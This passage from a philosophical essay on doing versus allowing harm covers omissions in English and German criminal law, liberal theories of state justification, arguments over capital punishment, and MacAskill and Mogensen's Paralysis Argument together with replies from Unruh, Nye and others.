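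Full coverage has more trouble with the race. If "I didn't feel like it" is always a sufficient justification, it also justifies leaving a child to drown in a pond. A natural reply is that the reason has to be stronger when more is at stake. But running the race would also save lives, so by that standard Woollard would need a strong reason not to run, and she stipulates that she has none. A defender of full coverage therefore has to condemn her for not running or find some other difference between the race and the pond.

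One difference is how often a person is called on to help. In a debate on Econlib, Matt Zwolinski says his opponent's strongest point is that a person can commit to rescuing every drowning child she meets and still live a rich, normal life. A commitment to rescue every starving child in the world would consume her life. Woollard relies on a similar difference when she tells Marshall that people must make substantial sacrifices only in emergencies that involve them personally, because they are close by, are the only ones who can help, or have met the victim.

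This explains why leaving a child to drown in the pond needs a strong justification and not running the charity race doesn't. It also suggests how to reconcile default exemption with the idea behind full coverage. Employees don't have to justify how they spend a day's leave, but their employer may have to justify the leave policy. Similarly, we can ask for a justification of the general permission not to run charity races. On Scanlon's test, the permission would be justified because people can't reasonably reject it, given how intrusive the alternative would be. Once the permission is justified, someone who stays at home doesn't need a reason of her own. This defence doesn't work for full exemption, because people can reasonably reject a permission that covers letting children drown.

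The permission may also cover single occasions without covering a whole life. Woollard thinks that people must regularly give more than trivial amounts to relieve poverty, and that most people in wealthy countries give far too little. On her view, someone who gives nothing today may need no justification, but someone who never gives anything does. It is hard to say when the second person goes wrong, since on each day she might still give tomorrow. A debt with no fixed repayment date raises the same difficulty, but the borrower still has to repay it.

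## Criminal law and state coercion: doing nothing as the default

English criminal law comes close to requiring a justification for inaction only when someone has a special duty to act. If you injure a stranger, a court will ask whether you had a good enough reason, but if you fail to prevent the same injury, you normally commit no offence, however easily you could have helped. Some political philosophers similarly hold that the state must justify its coercive laws to everyone but need not justify having no law.

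### Omissions in criminal law

English law makes exceptions for people with particular duties. Parents must feed their children, and in 1918 the courts upheld the murder convictions of a man and his partner who had starved his daughter to death. A contract can also create a duty. In 1902 a court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he left a level-crossing gate open and a train killed a man on the crossing. People who have created a danger also have a duty to act. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1983, a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he did nothing about a fire he had started. Like the woman who mistook poison for sugar, he had to act once he discovered the danger, even if he had created it by an innocent mistake.

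In England, a stranger who has no legal duty to help a toddler can watch the child drown in shallow water without committing an offence. Doing so would be an offence in Germany, where section 323c of the criminal code punishes people who don't help in an accident or emergency when help is needed and could reasonably be expected of them, for instance because they would face no substantial danger. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, far less than for homicide, which shows that a legal system can punish bystanders for failing to help without treating them as killers.

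The legal philosopher Andrew Simester defends the English default in *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* (2021). His main argument is that a ban removes one option, while a duty to act removes all but one while it lasts. If the law forbids you to drown the other swimmers at a beach, you can still swim, sunbathe or go home. If it requires you to save one of them, you can do nothing else until you have finished. A general duty to prevent harm would therefore leave people little room for their own projects and relationships. Bennett used a similar count of options to explain away the belief that killing is worse than letting die.

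Counting options is a poor measure of how much a law restricts someone, though. A ban on setting foot on the beach restricts people much more than a duty to share their sunscreen while they are there. Some duties to act also apply only to people who have chosen a certain activity. An air traffic controller must warn pilots whose planes are too close to each other, but nobody has to become one, so the duty is much like a ban on doing the job badly.

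Simester's argument is therefore strong against a duty to prevent harm whenever one can, but weak against a duty to carry out a rare and easy rescue. He accepts that the loss of liberty can matter less than the harm at stake, so he doesn't rule out a law like Germany's. He would object to convicting everyone on a crowded beach who failed to help a swimmer. He also thinks if we treated everyone who fails to pick up litter like the person who dropped it, we would lose sight of what the litterer did.

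One reply to Simester is that his default has no general class of failures to exempt. Any of us could have reduced countless harms, but my not reducing one of them counts as a failure only if somebody could expect me in particular to act. On this view, inaction is a candidate for criminal liability only if it defies a moral or social expectation.

According to this reply, the law treats actions in much the same way, because it doesn't hold people responsible for every harm that depends on what they did. Two English cases about heroin illustrate this. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a man who had filled a syringe and handed it to someone had not caused that person's death, because the victim chose to inject himself. In 2009 the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who had supplied heroin to her sister, watched her fall gravely ill, and failed to get medical help.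 Supplying the drug wasn't enough to make either of them responsible for the death, but injecting it into the victim would have been, and so was failing to deal with the danger afterwards. On this view, the basic rule is that nobody is liable for a harm just because it would not have happened if they had behaved differently. Liability requires a closer connection to the harm, and the rules about acts and the rules about omissions are two ways of establishing it.

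The law doesn't need a special exemption for everything people leave undone, but it still treats acts and omissions differently. Anyone who pushes a child into a pool can be liable, whatever their relationship to the child. If someone only fails to rescue her, an English court has to ask whether he was her parent or her lifeguard, or had put her in danger. Whether liability should depend on these facts turns on which expectations the law ought to enforce. If being the only person who can easily save a child is enough to create a duty, the law should also make an exception for the lone bystander. The drawback of the English default is that, until the law recognises that exception, he can let the child drown out of malice without being criminally liable.

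### No law as the default

Many liberal philosophers think that if citizens are free and equal, nobody may impose a law on others without justifying it to them. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) holds that coercive laws must be justified to all members of the public. As with his test for moral principles, any citizen with good reason to prefer no law can block a proposed one.

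People don't have to agree on which law is best. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, describes an example from Gaus in which Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris each have a different favourite among four proposed laws. They all think the same two proposals are better than no law, but for each of the other two, at least one person thinks it is worse than no law. Only the two that everyone prefers to no law are eligible, and a vote can decide between them.

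Gaus argues that this test allows a range of liberal states but tilts towards those that do less. Coercion counts against any law, so the more coercive a law is, the more likely somebody is to have reason to think it worse than no law at all. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* sets out why he considers high taxes more coercive than low ones. He expects the state to need more force to collect them, and he thinks they make some choices so expensive that people can no longer pursue them. In his view, everyone has reason to prefer a state that protects property to anarchy, and to want a minimal safety net, but some citizens have reason to reject the much heavier redistribution that John Rawls favoured.

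According to the same critique, protecting property is coercive too. Suppose one man owns a house in town and another in the country, and a second man is homeless. If the state transfers the town house to the homeless man, it threatens to punish the owner for keeping that house and the homeless man for taking the country house. If it leaves both houses with the owner, it threatens the homeless man twice, once over each house. The state can't avoid coercion by declining to redistribute, because it will still use force to decide who may live where.

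Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, argues that not even a minimal state would pass a test that requires the agreement of all reasonable people. Liberals who use such tests usually count people as reasonable if they are willing to cooperate on fair terms and accept that reasonable people disagree. Shadd describes an anarchist, modelled on Mikhail Bakunin, who meets both conditions. This anarchist regards a centralised state as a grave threat to freedom and equality, and would prefer a federation of free communes. He therefore has reason to reject even a state that provides only police and courts.

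Gaus could answer that anyone who reasons correctly will prefer protected property to anarchy. But the anarchist may reason correctly and still prefer anarchy, because he fears the state more, and his neighbours less, than most people do.

His case also shows why the default is unfair. His neighbours may have equally good reasons to reject a life without police, but their reasons can't prevent it, because the rule leaves people without law whenever they disagree. Anyone who wants the state to do nothing can therefore veto its action, even if other people will suffer as a result.

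Boettcher (2017), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, adds that state inaction can sustain coercion. Without employment rules or guaranteed health care, for example, workers may have to accept whatever terms an employer offers. Marxists call this structural coercion. If a citizen can intelligibly hold this view, she can reject any system of property that lacks such protections, while another citizen rejects any system that includes them. No system of property would then be acceptable to everyone, so the test would leave only the option of having no system at all, which wouldn't satisfy either citizen.

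### Excluding reasons instead of laws

Lister considers a different default. When citizens disagree, the state can set aside the *reasons* that some of them may reasonably reject and decide on the basis of those that remain. For instance, it might defend a tax by appealing to fairness, but not to the teachings of one religion. People may still disagree about how to weigh the reasons they share, but this doesn't prevent the state from acting.

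Boettcher also demands justification for political decisions about society's basic institutions, rather than for coercion as such. He requires reasons for choosing one arrangement over its alternatives. If leaving things as they are is itself a political decision, it needs the same kind of reasons.

Lister acknowledges that this default lets the state promote some ideals of the good life, provided that they rest on values nobody can reasonably reject. That is a drawback for liberals who want the state to stay neutral between such ideals.

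Lister's example of a ban on smoking in bars and restaurants shows how much the choice of default matters. Suppose the public consists of Ann and Ben, who both want to ban smoking in aeroplanes. Ann wants to ban it in bars as well. Ben would rather allow it in bars, but he would accept Ann's stricter law if the only alternative were to allow smoking everywhere.

| Default | What the bar ban has to compete with | Result |
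|---|---|---|
| No law, treating bars as a separate issue | Smoking in bars but not in planes | Ben objects, so there is no ban |
| No law, treating all smoking laws as one issue | Smoking everywhere | Both prefer the ban, so a vote may adopt it |
| Exclude contested reasons | Other policies that shared reasons could support | The legislature weighs those reasons and may decide either way |

The first two results both take "no law" as the default, but they differ because the phrase means something different in each. Lister argues that we can't group policies however we like. Otherwise a government could justify spending on opera by bundling it with the protection of property, since nearly everyone would rather have both than neither.

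Gaus proposes treating two issues separately unless someone can reasonably think that the answer to one depends on the answer to the other. For example, a person may reasonably accept property rights only if the state also helps the poor, but nobody reasonably accepts them only if it also pays for opera. Lister replies that reasonable people will disagree about which issues are connected and how coercive each law is, and therefore about which laws pass the test. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to settle what the state may do when people disagree.

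With the other default, the legislature couldn't ban smoking on the ground that a religion condemns it, but it could weigh the health of bar staff against the pleasure of smokers and the freedom of owners. If it decided not to ban smoking in bars, it would owe an explanation to the staff who breathe the smoke. When having no law is the default, Ben's objection is enough reason not to ban smoking, and the legislature owes the staff nothing further.

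### Whether a government can do nothing

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that governments can't rely on the distinction between acts and omissions, because a government always has some set of policies in force. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air, for example, it gives the factory a right to pollute.

Sunstein and Vermeule argue that capital punishment may be morally required if each execution prevents eighteen murders, a figure they take from a disputed study and ask readers to accept for the sake of argument. They imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies against murder, identical except that only one includes capital punishment. Choosing the package without executions is just as much a decision as choosing the other, and on that assumption far more people will die as a result. Most philosophers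 who believe in a constraint against killing also think that it gives way when enough lives are at stake.

Lee agrees in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* that a government can't describe its choice of policy as inaction. But opponents of the death penalty can instead rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In Foot's terms, a state starts the sequence that kills a prisoner when it executes him, but the sequence that kills a murder victim is started by the murderer. The state may have allowed the murder by choosing a policy, just as Woollard's donor allows harm by cancelling a direct debit.

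Lee also objects that the argument proves too much. After the United States repealed its federal speed limits in 1995, many states raised theirs, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next decade to the repeal. Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to saying that the federal government killed those people, and perhaps that it had to impose an absurdly low limit. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that their logic would also justify state injustices other than executions. If preventing eighteen murders is enough to override the constraint on killing, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for Foot's judge to frame an innocent man to prevent eighteen murders.

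Still, Lee doesn't think the distinction between doing and allowing settles the matter, because a state has a duty to protect its citizens. In one of Lee's examples, Sophie's five children may die in a camp. A prison guard will free them if she shoots a prisoner who murdered her husband and escaped punishment. It isn't obvious that she must refuse, since she has a strict duty to protect her children. A state that could save its citizens by executing murderers might be in a similar position.

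Lee's own answer is that the state, which forbids private revenge, can claim the sole right to punish only if it proves people's guilt and punishes them no more than they deserve. These limits may conflict with its duty to protect citizens, but the conflict alone doesn't show that protection must take priority.

A government that abolishes the death penalty has to justify its decision to the people whom executions might have saved, if there are any. It can do so by explaining why it may not punish anyone more than they deserve, even to save others. This seems a better reply to them than calling the absence of executions an omission.

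## Whether avoiding harm would require doing as little as possible

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, because nearly everything we do will eventually lead to somebody's death in a way that nobody can predict. They call this the Paralysis Argument. They think its conclusion is absurd, and offer the argument as a reason to give up some of the beliefs behind it. The standard it describes is much stricter than that of English courts, which do not hold people responsible for every harm that would not have happened if they had behaved differently.

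### A trip to the shop

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Southan, in *Summary*, sets out roughly as follows.

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason to do an equal amount of good.
3. The reason to do good yourself is no stronger than the reason to let the same good happen.
4. The moral importance of what we do depends mainly on its indirect effects over the very long run.
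5. We can't assume that these effects include much more good than harm.
6. Someone who stays still merely allows what happens in the far future.

It seems to follow that we should stay as still as we can until we starve.

The claim about indirect effects is the most surprising of these. Suppose you drive to the shop to buy milk. You slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child later that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child and its descendants will affect when other people conceive. Eventually the world will contain very different people than if you had stayed at home.

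MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that you have probably altered a conception once you have affected 700,000 days of people's lives. This figure looks too high. They assume that people produce one child each on average, and a 77-year life contains only about 28,000 days, so affecting 28,000 days should alter one conception on average. If you delay a hundred drivers on a single day, your chance of altering a conception that day is then about 1 in 280. But a small change to someone's day may also slightly change all their later days, and MacAskill and Mogensen note that affecting the rest of one person's life this way would be enough, on average, to alter one conception.

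Some of the new people will have accidents. The average American motorist has three or four in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal one. Once your trip has changed the identities of a few hundred future motorists, it has probably led to some deaths. It has probably also prevented about as many, because the people who would otherwise have existed would have had accidents too.

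Suppose one of these motorists kills a pedestrian sixty years from now. A chain of events leads from your driving to that death, so MacAskill and Mogensen count it as harm you have done. If you had stayed at home, a different motorist might have killed a different pedestrian, but you would only have failed to disrupt the events that led to that death.

"The Paralysis Argument" compares a trip to buy milk with rolling the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. You don't know how many sides the dice have or what numbers are on them. If you shake the box, you gain $1. If the total is below average, the dice save somebody's life, and otherwise they kill somebody. People who believe in a constraint on killing would presumably refuse to shake the box, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. Buying milk seems to involve a similar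 gamble for a similar gain.

Suppose that driving and staying at home are each as likely to lead to one death as to one rescue, with the same probabilities for both options. If a rescue counts as +1, a death you allow as −1 and a death you cause as −2, then staying at home comes out ahead. When each score is multiplied by its probability, the results add up to zero for staying at home and to less than zero for driving.

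| Choice | Rescue (chance ½) | Death (chance ½) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the shop | +1 | −2 | −½ |
| Staying still | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Driving, if good done also counted double | +2 | −2 | 0 |

If doing good had the same extra weight as doing harm, driving would score as well as staying still. The earlier case of the single vial of medicine counts against that extra weight for doing good, because it seems you should let someone else use the vial to save five people rather than use it yourself to save one.

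The gap grows with the number of lives. If the trip leads to 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues, driving scores −1,000 and staying still scores 0, and the benefit of a pint of milk is too small to make up the difference.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the good effects of ordinary actions may vastly outweigh the bad ones, since many people live long and mostly painless lives. That doesn't help much, because similar good things will happen if you stay at home. If there are ten rescues for every death, and a death you cause counts twice as much as one you allow, driving would score 10 − 2 = 8 and staying at home would score 10 − 1 = 9. A moderate could say that people needn't always choose the option with the higher score. But driving scores lower here only because it kills someone, and moderates don't usually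 think that getting groceries justifies killing.

### Earlier versions

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, credits Kagan with an earlier argument, from Kagan's chapter on doing harm, that an absolute ban on seriously harming innocent people leads to paralysis once we take risk into account. If no benefit could justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see how any benefit could justify even a small risk of killing one, and almost everything we do carries some such risk.

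A defender of constraints can reply that the ban on doing harm applies only when the chance of harm is above some threshold, or that enough good can override the ban. Nye argues that neither reply is enough. Chaos theory suggests that tiny disturbances can eventually set off or prevent a tornado. Nye imagines a hermit who curls up in a ball whenever he isn't tending his garden. Over a lifetime, even his movements are almost certain to kill people somewhere, so the risk passes any threshold. They will probably save about as many people as they kill. But if the ban forbids killing one person to save five, it surely forbids killing a thousand to save a thousand others and ourselves.

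Nye concludes that any plausible constraint on doing harm would require us to waste away or kill ourselves, and that we should therefore reject such constraints. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that avoiding harm would require doing as little as possible, but they don't rely on chaos theory. They call it a red herring, partly because chaotic systems can be less sensitive to small disturbances than linear ones.

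### Whether remote harms count

James Lenman had already objected that consequentialists have to judge acts by long-run effects that nobody can know. He thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "foresee" can't mean knowing for certain that harm will happen, or Lenman's view would permit reckless endangerment. If it means that the harm is likely enough, the threshold has to fall as the stakes rise. Suppose you are about to press a button for some modest benefit, and the chance that it will kill one person is just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should think again.

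Unruh has a simpler answer to Lenman. You can foresee that somebody will die because of your trip, even though you can't foresee who or how. Similarly, you have a reason not to tip an unknown chemical into a well even if all you know about it is that it will eventually turn poisonous.

Quinn suggested exempting some remote harms that are more directly due to other people's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a brutal dictator who wants to buy weapons from you. If you refuse, the dictator will buy them from a competitor and kill just as many civilians. Yet you should refuse, which suggests that you would be doing harm by selling them, even though the dictator chooses to kill. But unlike an arms trader, who knows what the weapons are for, a motorist knows nothing about the crimes that unborn strangers will commit.

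The length of the causal chain may also seem relevant, because on Woollard's account someone does harm only if every link between their behaviour and the harm is a suitable kind of fact, and a chain with millions of links will probably contain one that isn't. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a conjuror, Fantastico, who has a machine with millions of parts hidden in a box. All he knows is that if he presses the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will end up dead. He would clearly do harm by pressing it, however complicated the machine is. But that person is safe until Fantastico presses the button, whereas a trip to the shop doesn't single anyone out in this way.

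Another objection assumes that an action harms a person only if they would have been better off without it. People who exist because of your trip would not have been better off if you had stayed at home, since they would never have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many opponents of consequentialism reject this account of harm, and that most of the victims they have in mind would have existed anyway. For example, a motorist who exists because of your trip may run over a pedestrian who would have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by your trip also owed their existence to it, and many accidents would happen in that time.

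### Whether staying still avoids doing harm

The argument also assumes that a motionless person only allows later harms. But staying still can itself do harm, as in Bennett's example of the man who suffocates a woman by staying still on her chest. On Bennett's account, you make something happen if most of the other ways you could have moved would have prevented it. One particular future may depend on your staying exactly where you are, so perhaps you bring it about as much as you would bring about another by driving.

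MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you can bring about a whole history without bringing about each event in it. Suppose that three people will die if you stay still, and that each of your other options would lead to the deaths of just two of them, with every pair equally common. On Bennett's test, by staying still you bring about the combination of three deaths, because no other option leads to all three. But you merely allow each single death, because it would also happen under two-thirds of the alternatives. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this is hard to grasp, and that they aren't sure what makes the man on the woman's chest a killer.

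Unruh thinks moderates would gain little even if staying still counted as doing harm. Every option would then involve doing harm, and we would presumably have to choose the one that did the least. That would probably mean devoting our lives to reducing future harm.

### When nobody's risk goes up

A trip to the shop is as likely to save any particular person from a distant accident as to put them in one. It leaves everyone else's prospects unchanged and slightly improves yours, so perhaps nobody could reasonably object to it in advance.

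MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of an example from Kamm. A community is thinking of buying an ambulance with an on-board artificial intelligence. When the ambulance is rushing patients to hospital, the system will make it impossible to brake for someone in the way if stopping would lead to more deaths than driving on. Everyone may be more likely to survive if the community buys the ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong.

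Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a version of the reply meant to avoid this problem. On this view, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the behaviour, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm.

An earlier version in Unruh's thesis uses the example of a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts the rock there, she endangers the drivers below. But suppose a rock is already there, likely to fall, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different driver. Ann will have harmed that driver, but she hasn't increased anyone's risk. Unruh thinks swapping the rocks is much easier to justify than putting one on an empty rail, and that driving to the shop is like swapping them.

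Unruh's test applies to the risk of each particular harm, not to a person's overall prospects. Kamm's ambulance fails the test because it makes people more likely to be run over and killed, even though it also makes them more likely to survive other emergencies. A company whose product causes one kind of cancer can't defend itself by saying that the product prevents another kind just as often. But a community may buy an ordinary extra ambulance, which will cause a few accidents, if it also trains its drivers well enough to prevent as many accidents.

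This explains why shaking Fortuna's box seems so different from buying milk. The dice expose people to a new danger, death by enchantment, even if they are just as likely to save someone from another danger. A trip to the shop does not change anyone's risk of dying in a distant road accident.

However, the test depends on how finely we divide harms. If dying under an ambulance and dying for lack of one were the same kind of harm, Kamm's ambulance would pass. If accidents you indirectly cause were a different kind of harm from other accidents, a trip to the shop would fail. Unruh's way of dividing harms is the natural one, but a critic can ask for a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on the verdicts it leads to.

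The case of the two assassins is also a problem for Unruh's 2023 principle. If Baxter is certain to shoot Victor at the same moment, Sassan doesn't increase Victor's risk by shooting him. The principle therefore seems to imply that shooting Victor is no harder to justify than letting him die. Unruh suggests that we resist such conclusions because a real killer could never be sure that the victim would have died anyway. Woollard agrees that harming someone is much easier to justify if it leaves them no worse off, but such harm could still be harder to justify than letting them die.

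### Bank robbers, parents and invisible victims

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives a similar example, in which you cut Eric off in traffic, unaware that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late, and the robbery unfolds differently. That exact robbery wouldn't have happened without you, but you haven't harmed anyone in the bank. Perhaps a motorist who changes which child a stranger conceives hasn't harmed that child's victims either. Ann's rocks are a closer match to your trip to the shop, because the trip changes who dies, whereas Eric presumably robs much the same people either way.

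The essay's main argument compares paralysis with anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Like buying milk, having a child starts an endless chain of good and bad effects, so if those effects make buying milk wrong, they should make having children wrong too. Most deontologists have rejected anti-natalism, and the essay argues that they are probably right because they have thought carefully about the question for generations. It concludes that they can reject the Paralysis Argument as well.

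This comparison shows how much deontologists would give up by accepting paralysis, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument. People who have thought hard about whether a child's life will be worth living may never have considered how many strangers the child's descendants will kill.

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell considers appealing to the Doctrine of Double Effect, a suggestion he credits to David O'Brien. People who buy milk don't intend the deaths that follow, so a constraint that covers only intended harm doesn't lead to paralysis. But that constraint also doesn't forbid driving over the man in Foot's Rescue II, because the rescuers don't intend his death.

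Nye describes an even stranger result of applying a constraint only to intended harm. If you could save five patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by driving over four people to deliver a drug, you would have to prefer killing the four.

Chappell suspects that our objections to doing harm mostly depend on how vivid the victim is. We react strongly to harming someone we can see or touch, and hardly at all to harming unknown people in the distant future. If vividness is a poor reason to give one death more weight than another, the constraint on driving over the man on the road may be no better founded than a constraint on buying milk. On Unruh's view, the moderate can answer that the man on the road would face a danger he didn't face before, even if the rescuers never saw him.

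### Living for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to avoid paralysis is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit the long-term future. In the example with 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues, an action would have to do more than 1,000 lives' worth of *extra* good to be preferable to staying still, which a trip to the shop can't do. Nye doubts that even a life spent earning money for charity could do enough good, since it might save hundreds or thousands of people while indirectly killing far more.

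Work that makes human extinction less likely might do enough good, because so many people could live in the future. MacAskill and Mogensen quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This would permit people to act only if they devoted their whole lives to the long-term future. They accept that this requirement is extraordinarily demanding, but point out that consequentialism implies a similar one. Deontologists who gave this answer could no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding.

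The essay on altruistic longtermism objects that this escape fails on MacAskill and Mogensen's own assumptions. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an astronomical scale more likely. Staying still does not secure the same benefits in this case, so the harm done must be weighed against the good done. If harm counts double, the expected good in the longer future must be more than twice the expected harm, by enough to make up for the deaths that any action causes. MacAskill and Mogensen might think the future will be good enough to meet this condition. But their own button example suggests that a small chance of a terrible enough outcome should make us reconsider.

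The escape also assumes that adding happy people makes the world better. A deontologist who thinks we have reasons to make people happy, but no reason to create additional happy people, would see much less good in preventing extinction.

### Which belief to give up

Moderates can't avoid paralysis by making the moral difference between doing and allowing harm smaller. Suppose a death you cause counts only 1% more than a death you allow. A trip to buy milk that leads to 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues would then be as bad as allowing ten deaths, which is still far too much harm to justify getting milk. So moderates have to give up the distinction entirely or deny that such remote deaths count as harm done in the sense that needs special justification.

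Denying this is the smaller change. English criminal law already combines a limit of this kind with a distinction between acts and omissions, and moderates could do the same by adopting Unruh's principle or something like it. They could keep their verdict on Rescue II, because the rescuers would greatly increase the risk to the man on the road.

People who think inaction never needs justifying have even more reason to exclude remote deaths. If a death you allow counts for nothing, staying still scores +½ in the original example instead of 0, while driving still scores −½. The gap doubles, and the only option sure to need no justification is to sit at home and starve. They could avoid this conclusion by also exempting actions that increase nobody's risk. The Paralysis Argument would then give them no further reason to change their view, but they would still have to say that a bystander needs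 no reason for leaving a child to drown in a pond.
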